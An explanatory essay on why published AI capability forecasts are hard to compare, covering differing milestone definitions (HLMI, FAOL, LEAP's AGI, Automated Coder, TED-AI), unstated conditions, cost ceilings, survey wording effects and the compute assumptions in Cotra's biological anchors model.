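# Hidden assumptions that make AI capability forecasts hard to compare

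## When are two AI forecasts about the same thing?

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, such as doing most office work as well as a skilled person. Published estimates differ by decades. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended a list of nine predictions, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), with "AGI 2027", without defining AGI (artificial general intelligence). A few months earlier, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put AGI at 2050. It defined AGI roughly as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at most non-physical work, for at most five times the cost.

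The two dates are 23 years apart, but the forecasters may disagree much less than that about how fast AI is improving. Benaich could have in mind a system that the LEAP experts also expect in the late 2020s but would not call AGI, or the two sides could really disagree. Readers can't tell which from the dates alone, because each date depends on normalizing assumptions, which are conditions and units that a forecaster holds fixed, often without writing them down. Without these assumptions, a forecast's number has no definite meaning.

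### The curve behind a date

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of picking one. For example, they might give a milestone (the event being forecast) a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2060, leaving 30% for later years or never. Plotted by calendar year, these probabilities form a curve that starts near zero and climbs. The median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, here 2040.

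A median date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is about the timing, or how much probability they assign to the event never happening. The LEAP experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so half of the probability falls outside that 26-year window. A panel that was sure of the date to within a year could have reported the same median.

People who quote an AGI timeline in conversation may not mean the median. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, an essay, covers several possible meanings. The average arrival time is infinite or undefined for anyone who puts any probability on AGI never arriving. One can instead average over only the cases in which AGI does arrive, or use the median, which the essayist guesses most people do. A commenter on the essay thinks of the mode, the single most likely year, which tends to be earlier.

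### Four things that have to match

A compact way to write a forecast is

P(E arrives by t | C, I)

which reads: the probability that milestone E arrives by date t, given conditions C and information I. E includes whatever test decides that the milestone has happened. C covers the circumstances that the forecaster takes for granted, such as peace or steady investment. I is what the forecaster knew, and in practice it comes down to a date. Letting t run through the years traces out the curve, and a summary statistic, usually the median date, reduces the curve to one number.

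Two forecasts are comparable if E, C, I and the statistic all match, or if someone can give a defensible conversion between them.

Most pairs of published forecasts fail this test, including some that appear to agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median date was 2047. LEAP's superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also had a median date of 2047, but for AGI.

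| | State of AI Report | LEAP superforecasters | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | "AGI", undefined | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI, as LEAP defines it, exists | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| C | None stated | This happens before 2100 | Science continues without major disruption |
| I | October 2026 | April to May 2026 | October 2023 |
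| Statistic | A year, with no probability | The panel's median | The year in which the average of all respondents' curves reaches 50% |
| Date | 2027 | 2047 | 2047 |

Researchers and superforecasters both arrived at 2047, but they were dating different events, one of which includes all physical work, and the researchers answered two and a half years earlier. The matching year is therefore not evidence that they agree. The statistics also differ. Each respondent to Grace and colleagues gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each set of three, then averaged the curves. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so the method can't represent a respondent's belief that the milestone may never come. LEAP asked about that possibility separately, and the median panelist put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%.

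That 80% allows a conversion. The LEAP experts' 2050 holds only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get the plain probability for an earlier date t, multiply:

P(E by t) = P(E by t | E by 2100) × P(E by 2100)

For 2050 this gives 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and for 2065 it gives 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. The unconditional 50% point therefore lies between those years, around 2057 if the probability rises evenly. The result is rough, since the 80% and the 2050 are separate panel medians and may come from different people. Still, it makes the experts' headline date about seven years later using only the panel's numbers. We can't do the same conversion for "AGI 2027" because E is blank.

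A forecast's publication year can mislead readers about what information the forecasters had. Grace and colleagues' answers date from October 2023, but the paper came out in a journal in October 2025. It was still the most recent large expert survey available to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues in early 2026 for *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review for the research organization RAND. The evidence can also change while a survey is open. LEAP asked its panelists how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, so a panelist who answered on May 10 could have seen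 evidence that wasn't available in April.

Individual forecasters also change their minds, sometimes in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, researchers at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved their AGI dates later during 2025. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. The same person can therefore seem to be growing more or less confident in fast progress, depending on which two statements a reader compares. The same source notes that group averages can shift because different people are answering, even when nobody has changed their mind.

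Some forecasters state the condition their forecast depends on, which makes it a conditional forecast. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) gives the chance that AI progress speeds up threefold, assuming tests have shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert said 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%, both somewhat higher than without that assumption. METR also asked about AI beating humans on the day-long tasks of a test called RE-Bench. Both groups agreed that such a result would tell them little, because many already expected AI to max out RE-Bench by 2027.

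The arithmetic of probability explains the difference. A forecaster's plain estimate is a weighted mix of two cases:

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

If a forecaster is already nearly certain of an assumption C, adding C as a condition changes the forecast very little. Whether two forecasts both assume C therefore matters most when C is in real doubt. Forecasts that differ only in whether they assume that computers will still exist in 2035 are comparable for practical purposes, but they may not be if they differ over whether governments will restrict AI training.

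### Units, conditions and definitions

The terms that forecasters leave unstated fall into three groups. They are worth separating because the repair is different in each.

Forecasts can differ because they measure progress in different units. Suppose two people predict when AI will finish "a week-long task", and both believe that the length of task AI can handle doubles every six months. One takes a week to be 40 hours of work, and the other takes it to be all 168 hours on the clock. The second figure is 4.2 times the first, or about two doublings, so their dates are about a year apart even though they agree about what AI will do. Once both have said what they mean by a week, simple arithmetic is enough to convert one forecast to the other's units.

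Conditions are the circumstances that a forecaster holds fixed. Two people might agree that the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if chip factories keep running. The first assumes they will and reports a median of 2035. The second allows a 20% chance of a war that would close the factories and prevent the milestone from arriving by 2035. That lowers the chance by 2035 to 40%, so the second person reports a later median. Converting one forecast into the other requires an estimate of the probability of war, and any error in that estimate carries over into the result.

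What counts as the milestone depends on the forecaster's definition. One forecaster might say that AI can do an accountant's job once it passes the professional exams, while another might wait until a company closes its books for a year with no human accountant. Converting one date into the other requires estimating the time between the two events, and that estimate may be as contested as the original question.

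In this notation, definitions are part of E and conditions are part of C. The choice of units can be an unstated assumption in E, when the milestone is a threshold on some scale, or in I, when the forecaster extends a trend measured on that scale.

Matching all of these would not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues concluded that unclear definitions account for only some of the disagreement over AGI dates, since people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

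### Where the dates come from

Published dates come from a handful of methods, and each tends to hide different terms.

A survey, such as the one by Grace and colleagues, collects answers from many specialists once. Anyone can read its wording of E and C, but each respondent may understand it differently.

A forecaster panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes changes over time easier to interpret. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. Question platforms such as Metaculus instead let many volunteers put probabilities on public questions. Each question needs resolution criteria, a written test that decides whether the event has happened. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these criteria lead to earlier dates on platforms than in surveys, since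 an event narrow enough to check is usually easier to achieve than the broad idea behind it.

Compute-based models start from the inputs to AI development. A modern AI system learns by adjusting a very large number of internal settings until it fits its training data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for the leading AI models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010.

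Developers also find methods that reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. A new method that needs only a third of the operations gives the same result as the old method used with three times the computing power. Effective compute multiplies this gain by the increase in training compute, so a developer who uses four times the training compute and adopts the new method raises effective compute twelvefold. That increase is relative to the methods of some reference date, and forecasters do not all choose the same date.

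A compute-based model estimates how much compute a milestone requires and then projects when developers will have it. The AI Futures Project uses such a model to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep for coding than keep its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model used METR's measurements of task length to set the effective compute needed for this milestone. Forecasters have to state the units in a compute-based model because the units are among its inputs. Their assumption that the inputs will keep growing is easier to overlook.

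Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend without modeling the inputs behind it. Forecasters often use METR's measurements of task length, which show that the length of task AI could complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Such a forecast depends on what the trend measures and whether it continues.

Personal judgment is the loosest method and probably the most quoted. A person weighs whatever seems relevant and names a date or a likelihood, as company leaders do in interviews and writers do at length. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) revisits Todd's March 2025 essay, which argued that there was "a significant chance" of AGI by 2030 because four drivers of progress would continue through 2028. Readers can inspect the reasoning, but to compare the claim with LEAP's curve, they have to decide what percentage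 "significant" means.

Forecasters who give numbers can leave the same kind of gap. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* puts several researchers' ranges on one chart, but the researchers had used different kinds of interval. To show them all as 80% ranges, the compiler "had to really guess or extrapolate", and apologized to any forecaster whose view the chart got wrong.

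## Which event is being dated?

Published forecasts repeatedly use eight milestones, and people have called most of them AGI. They differ in how good the AI has to be, how much of human work it has to cover and how much it may cost to run. Some are reached as soon as a laboratory could build the system, others only when customers can buy it or when it has changed the economy.

### What each milestone requires

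Two of the eight come from the expert survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace and colleagues defined HLMI by tasks. It arrives when unaided machines can beat people at "every task" on both quality and cost. They defined full automation of labor (FAOL) by occupations. It arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. For both, respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both definitions include physical work, such as plumbing and surgery.

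LEAP's definition of AGI is narrower. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it goes on sale.

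The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones of its own, including the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace a leading AI company's programmers. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a test for this milestone. If moved to the present day, the AI would have to get as much coding done on its own as the company's programmers do without any AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

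The group's broader milestone is TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, an AI must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

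Metaculus has two AGI questions. The criteria of the harder one also govern Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction-market site. A single system has to pass four tests:

- pass as human through two hours of questioning by judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, when someone equips it with suitable robotics
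- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad question-and-answer test
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer

The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, omits the robotics requirement. It combines a less demanding conversation test with a test of common-sense language understanding, the mathematics section of the SAT and an old Atari game.

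The milestone "transformative AI" is defined by its consequences. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often interpret this as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

| Milestone | How good | How much work | Physical work | Cost ceiling | Status of the AI |
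|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Better than human workers | Every task | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | Possible |
| FAOL | Better than human workers | Every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | Possible |
| LEAP's AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times the cost of human labor | On sale |
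| Automated Coder | Equal to the company's coders working without AI | All coding at a leading AI company | No | 5% of the company's computing power | Built |
| TED-AI | Equal to top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested as 95% of US remote jobs | No | Any tenth of those jobs on half of US AI computing power | Built |
| Metaculus, general AI | Passes four tests | Those tests only | One model car | None | Publicly described |
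| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Passes four easier tests | Those tests only | No | None | Publicly described |
| Transformative AI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None | In use, with very large effects |

HLMI demands more ability than LEAP's AGI, but it could in principle arrive first because it only has to be possible. The harder Metaculus question can't be clearly ranked above or below the others either. If an AI took over most office work but judges could still tell that it wasn't a person, the question would stay open. Even so, Metaculus's median date is early, as Sarma and colleagues would expect from the question's narrow criteria. The median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

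The table leaves out two differences between the definitions. LEAP compares AI with humans as of 2025, and the AI Futures Project compares it with present-day workers. Grace and colleagues gave no year for the "human workers" that machines have to beat, so a respondent may think the HLMI threshold rises as accountants, for example, get better by using AI tools. LEAP and Metaculus also require one system to do everything, while a thousand specialized programs could together satisfy HLMI.

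HLMI doesn't always refer to the same event. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the initials stood for human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines together being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no condition on cost. Sarma and colleagues list a third definition, from a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which a machine only has to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

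The term "AGI" covers an even wider range of events. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared the computing needs of AI with those of the human brain, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues report this as a date for AGI, as does the AI Futures Project, which corrects the label in a footnote.

LEAP defines AGI in two ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the results gives the definition above in its main text, but a footnote defines AGI timelines by the first year in which a commercial system beats the best human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote's definition requires more ability and has no cost ceiling, which makes it close to TED-AI. The post ties the panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 to the main-text definition, so that is the safer reading of the 2050 figure too. A reader who relied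 on the footnote would think the experts were dating a much stronger system.

A single forecaster's record can also mix events. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) graphs Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI since 2018. The median falls from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November 2020. The 2050 figure comes from the 40% chance that Kokotajlo gave HLMI by 2040, and the 2030 figure from a statement that "the point of no return" had about a 50% chance of happening by 2030. The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI, and it could come well before machines can do every task. Some of the 20-year shift may therefore come from the change of event.

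The definitions seem to matter much less when one person dates two carefully defined events at the same time. In January 2026 Eli Lifland's medians were mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI, two and a half years apart. Kokotajlo's were late 2029 for AC, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and December 2030 for TED-AI, about a year apart. Both forecasters expect AI that automates coding to speed up the research that leads to TED-AI. Someone who doubts that would put the two dates further apart.

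### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The largest gap between two milestones comes from the AI Impacts survey. Of its 2,778 participants, 1,714 answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). Their combined forecasts gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

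These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is, on the face of it, a set of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every set of tasks too, so HLMI should bring FAOL with it. In that case, for any date t,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The answers break this rule by a wide margin. The HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recomputed the published curves and found that FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

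In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants got the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, so no individual respondent had to be inconsistent for this to happen. But the two groups came from the same pool of researchers, and a difference of 69 years is too large to put down to who happened to be in which group. Earlier rounds of the survey also had a large gap. In the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 50% date was 2061 for HLMI and about 2138, or 122 years away, for FAOL. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164. The gap therefore went from 77 years to 104 and then to 69.

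Grace and colleagues called the result surprising and wrote that they didn't know what caused it. Their curve fitting did not cause the gap, which already appears in the raw numbers that Adamczewski tabulated. Among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

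Grace and colleagues offered several explanations for the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that respondents reacted to the wording and would have given similar dates if they had thought both questions through. Calling it a framing effect doesn't identify which part of the wording caused the gap.

Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those who feared a war or an economic collapse could have given later dates for FAOL. As a rough estimate, suppose that FAOL and HLMI are the same event, that it has a 50% chance of happening by 2047 without a disruption, and that a disruption with probability d would prevent it before then. The chance of FAOL by 2047 is then 0.5 × (1 − d), which is below 20% only if d is above 60%. Few people who put HLMI at 2047 are likely to have thought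 a disruption on that scale more likely than not, so this condition probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The questions that came before FAOL are a better candidate. Respondents first had to say when AI could fully automate the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. A single task or occupation that machines can't handle is enough to delay either milestone, but only the FAOL group had just thought about which would be hardest. AI Impacts could test this by asking people to name the hardest task immediately before they answer the HLMI question.

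Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently. Grace and colleagues suggested that people might include physical work when thinking about occupations but forget it when thinking about tasks. They also suggested that people might take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, contrary to the question's instructions.

Adamczewski's analysis gives this some support. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL curves form two clusters, with many respondents near 0% and many near 100%. The HLMI curves don't split this way in any year. We would expect two clusters if some respondents dated the first machine that could do the work and others dated the last worker's replacement. The clusters could also come from a real disagreement about how hard the last few occupations will be to automate.

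Another possible explanation for the gap is that a job is more than a list of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labor market, predicts that many jobs will change instead of disappearing, with AI taking some tasks and people keeping those at which they still have an advantage. But this prediction concerns partial automation. Under HLMI people have no such tasks left, so the argument can explain the gap only if respondents took "every task" to mean something like "most tasks I can think of".

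Adamczewski's own solution is to merge the two sets of answers, which gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, though part of the change comes from a different way of combining individual forecasts. Adamczewski also found that writers had quoted the HLMI figures far more widely than the FAOL figures. A merged curve prevents them from citing only 2047 and leaving out the less convenient half of the survey. But 2073 has a clear meaning only if both groups were dating the same event. If one group was dating feasibility and part of the other was dating adoption, 2073 is not a forecast for either event.

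Two wordings of nearly the same question in this survey gave answers 69 years apart, so we can learn very little from the three-year gap between its forecast of 2047 and the LEAP experts' 2050.

### Possible, built, on sale, in use

Much of the confusion over full automation of labor (FAOL) is about which stage the AI must have reached. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second, operational deployment, widely used products or workflows include the capability. In the third, the capability measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

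Comparing the eight milestones requires a slightly finer scale. An AI can be feasible before it exists. When Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, they counted a task as feasible if a top laboratory could build an AI to do it in under a year, even if the laboratory chose not to. Deployment also covers two events, since a product can be on sale for years before most firms use it.

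HLMI and FAOL both belong at the start of this scale. The paper by Grace and colleagues prints both questions in full, and each includes the sentence "Think feasibility, not adoption." Yet Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". AI Impacts' results page may give readers the same mistaken impression, because it includes the instruction under HLMI but not under FAOL. But even the shorter FAOL wording refers to machines that "could be built", which is about feasibility.

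Both groups were supposed to date the moment when the machines become possible, so the 69-year gap does not estimate how long the economy would take to adopt machines that can already do everything. A labor ministry that mistakenly read FAOL as requiring deployment could conclude that it would have until the next century to prepare, even if HLMI arrived in 2047.

Sarma and colleagues also make the gap look natural by describing the HLMI question, in their chapter on methods, with Müller and Bostrom's wording, under which a machine needs to match only a typical person in most professions. With that wording, it would make sense for HLMI to come decades before machines that beat everyone at everything, but the HLMI question in the 2023 survey set the same bar as the FAOL question.

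These slips make one explanation for the gap more believable. If professional reviewers with the paper in hand can read FAOL as a question about deployment, some respondents partway through a long questionnaire probably did too.

The difference between a model existing and being on sale has become easier to see in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic deployed its Claude Mythos Preview model internally on February 24 and announced it on April 7, six weeks later. Anthropic at first restricted the model to selected organizations. According to Anthropic's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, went on general sale on June 9. That was 15 weeks after Mythos Preview's first internal deployment.

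The delay between a model's first internal use and the publication of its score affected what forecasters knew. A version of Mythos Preview had been running inside Anthropic for eight weeks when the LEAP survey opened, and METR published the model's score three days before the survey closed. That score was close to what LEAP's experts forecast for the end of the year, so most of the progress they expected by December had probably already taken place.

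Fifteen weeks hardly matters to a forecast for 2050, but it is significant for dates in the late 2020s, and companies may hold later models back for longer. Sarma and colleagues point out that legal, regulatory or strategic reasons could keep an AGI-level system inside its developer for some time. An unreleased model could therefore be an Automated Coder without meeting LEAP's definition, which requires a commercial system. It would not meet Metaculus's definition until someone described it in public. The AI Futures Project has begun to allow for this in grading its earlier scenario. It now estimates separately how much public and internal models speed up AI research; previously it used one number for both.

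Adoption is another separate measurement, and revenue is a rough guide to it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the annual revenue of the frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing roughly fourfold a year. That was about 0.02% of the $100 trillion it used as a stand-in for most of the world economy. At that growth rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this calculation only a little weight because every earlier fast-growing technology sector leveled off.

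Later in 2026 the group began using revenue to help date AC, by guessing how much the leading company would be earning when the milestone arrived. This uses a measure of adoption to date a capability. The group acknowledged that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies set aside for serving customers, and it gave more weight to an estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers.

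Past technologies took a long time to affect the economy after people started using them. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found productivity gains in American factories two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will be as slow, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Capable AI systems might also help with their own deployment. But we can't infer from any of this how quickly firms will reorganize around AI, and with electricity, most of the delay came after factories had started using it.

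Transformative AI is the milestone that depends most on this last delay, and its date is ambiguous even in hindsight. Suppose that an AI built in 2030 leads to a tenfold acceleration of growth by 2040. Two forecasters who agree on everything that happened could still date transformative AI ten years apart, one to 2030, when the AI was built, and the other to 2040, when the growth showed up in the statistics.

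### An AI that beats most professionals at ten times the price

Cost ceilings are easy to overlook, but they can determine whether the forecast event has happened. For example, an AI might do 95% of the non-physical tasks in every office occupation better than nine in ten professionals. Anyone could buy it, but running it would cost ten times as much as paying a person for the same work.

The AI isn't HLMI or FAOL, because it costs more than human workers and because both require machines that can also do physical work. LEAP's main-text definition excludes it too, since that definition caps the cost at five times that of human labor and the AI costs twice the cap. The definition in LEAP's footnote has no cap, and the AI fails it only because it doesn't outperform the very best people.

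For an Automated Coder, what matters is how much computing power the company has. If the company's programmers cost W a year, this AI would cost 10W to do the same work, and it may use only 5% of the company's computing power. If the company spends C a year on computing, the AI qualifies when

10W ≤ 0.05 × C

or when C is at least 200 times W. The same AI could therefore be an Automated Coder at a company with enormous data centers and fall short at a smaller one. The TED-AI test also has a ceiling in computing power. An AI with this price and the skill of top experts would pass if half of the country's AI chips could run enough copies to do a tenth of the remote jobs.

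Price doesn't matter for the Metaculus questions, so the AI's chances depend on whether it can pass as human and, for the harder question, build the model car. Whether it would count as transformative depends on who buys it. At ten times the price, few firms would use it to replace bookkeepers. But some would pay for it in drug discovery or chip design, where a better result can be worth far more than the salary of the person who would otherwise do the work, and faster research could still speed up growth.

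The cost of running an AI usually changes over time. An AI that costs ten times as much as a human needs one halving to reach LEAP's ceiling of five times the human cost, and log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings to reach parity, the survey's threshold. If running costs halved every year, it would reach LEAP's ceiling after one year and the survey's threshold after about 3.3 years. If they halved every two years, it would take two years and about 6.6 years, respectively.

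Different cost ceilings can thus separate two dates by several years, which is a lot for forecasts that cluster around 2030. But that is far too little to explain the gap between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, which have the same ceiling anyway.

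## How much computing power does the forecast assume?

Two forecasters can define a milestone identically, including its cost ceiling, and still date it a decade apart because they expect AI developers to have different amounts of computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, the landmark compute-based forecast of the early 2020s, shows how this happens. There are now six years of data to check its inputs against.

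### From a budget to a date

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The hypotheses that Cotra weighted most heavily start from the human brain and use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the AI performs per second when it works at human speed. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of work it takes to produce one useful training example. The last term is the number of examples needed, which rises with P, the number of adjustable settings in the AI. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and the median requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP depending on the horizon.

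Other hypotheses use the learning in one human lifetime, the size of the human genome, or all the computation over the course of evolution that led to the human brain. According to a review of timeline models by the research group Epoch AI, the estimates range from 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime hypothesis to 10⁵² FLOP at the high end of the evolution hypothesis. Cotra weighted the hypotheses and combined them into a single probability distribution.

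To get a date, Cotra then projected the largest training run that anyone could afford in each year:

affordable compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run × algorithmic gain since 2020

The AI becomes affordable in the year when this product passes the requirement. In the 2020 model, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years after that. Spending on the largest run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the leading economy's GDP. Spending would reach that ceiling in the early 2040s and grow more slowly afterward. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median date of 2052.

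People who quote a compute requirement can easily leave out the year whose algorithms it assumes. Cotra gives requirements in "2020 FLOP", the number of operations a developer using 2020 methods would need. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 falls to about 1.4 × 10³² by 2026. Someone who compares the original 10³⁵ with the operations in a 2026 training run will overstate the remaining gap about 700-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that error pushes the forecast date back by almost five years.

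### Which inputs events have overtaken

Cotra's 2020 numbers for price and spending imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released that year.

The growth after 2025 looks too slow, though. The model's training compute grows only about 1.9-fold a year from then on, because Cotra expected spending to rise less steeply once a run cost a billion dollars. That gives about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap is small so far, but it will widen quickly if training compute keeps growing at near its recent rate.

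The larger error was in algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, uses a 2025 review by John Crox to compare Cotra's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure is 3.0. Cotra also left out the lengthening of training runs, which lets a developer use more compute on the same chips. As a result, the forecast has effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in the measurements.

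In a simplified version of the model, the assumed growth rate of training compute changes the forecast by about ten years. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. This example assumes that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times as much. Developers would reach that level around 2042 if training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and around 2032 if it grew 10.7-fold.

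The assumed growth rate also affects how many years apart two forecasts will be if they assume different computing requirements. Going from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP takes about 13 years if computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, but only about 7 years if it grows 10.7-fold. People who expect fast growth should therefore find it easier to agree on a date, even if they disagree widely about how much computing power the AI needs.

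According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra put most of the work into estimating the computing requirement and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. Cotra acknowledged having spent the least time on algorithms. Much of the criticism at the time focused on the stranger anchors, such as evolution, but Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

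Other forecasters would have done worse than Cotra on compute. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with superforecasters' answers from a 2022 tournament. Their median answers imply that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $35 million and use about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. They also expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. On that path, a thousandfold increase in training compute takes about 27 years, compared with 11 on Cotra's. Using their inputs in Cotra's model would give a much later date without changing any assumption about AI itself.

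In 2022, Cotra moved the forecast's median from 2052 to 2040. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because Cotra had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative AI and had become more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough. So part of the 12-year shift comes from a change in the event being forecast. Cotra's estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 also rose almost tenfold.

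### Training runs, experiments, customers and the world's chips

"Compute" can refer to several different budgets, and they have been growing at different rates.

Cotra's model concerns the largest training run. Before that run, a developer's researchers test methods in many smaller experiments, which together can use far more computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose paper on slowdowns comes up below, assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of a company's research compute. A company can therefore triple the size of its largest run by moving chips from experiments to training, without buying more, but it can do this only a few times before the experiments run out of chips.

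Companies also need computing power to run finished models for customers, which is called inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of one company's chips, in which 64% go to research on making models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and the rest to other research, safety filters and idle time. Milestones that set a cost ceiling, such as HLMI and LEAP's AGI, depend on inference as well as training, because the AI has to run within that ceiling.

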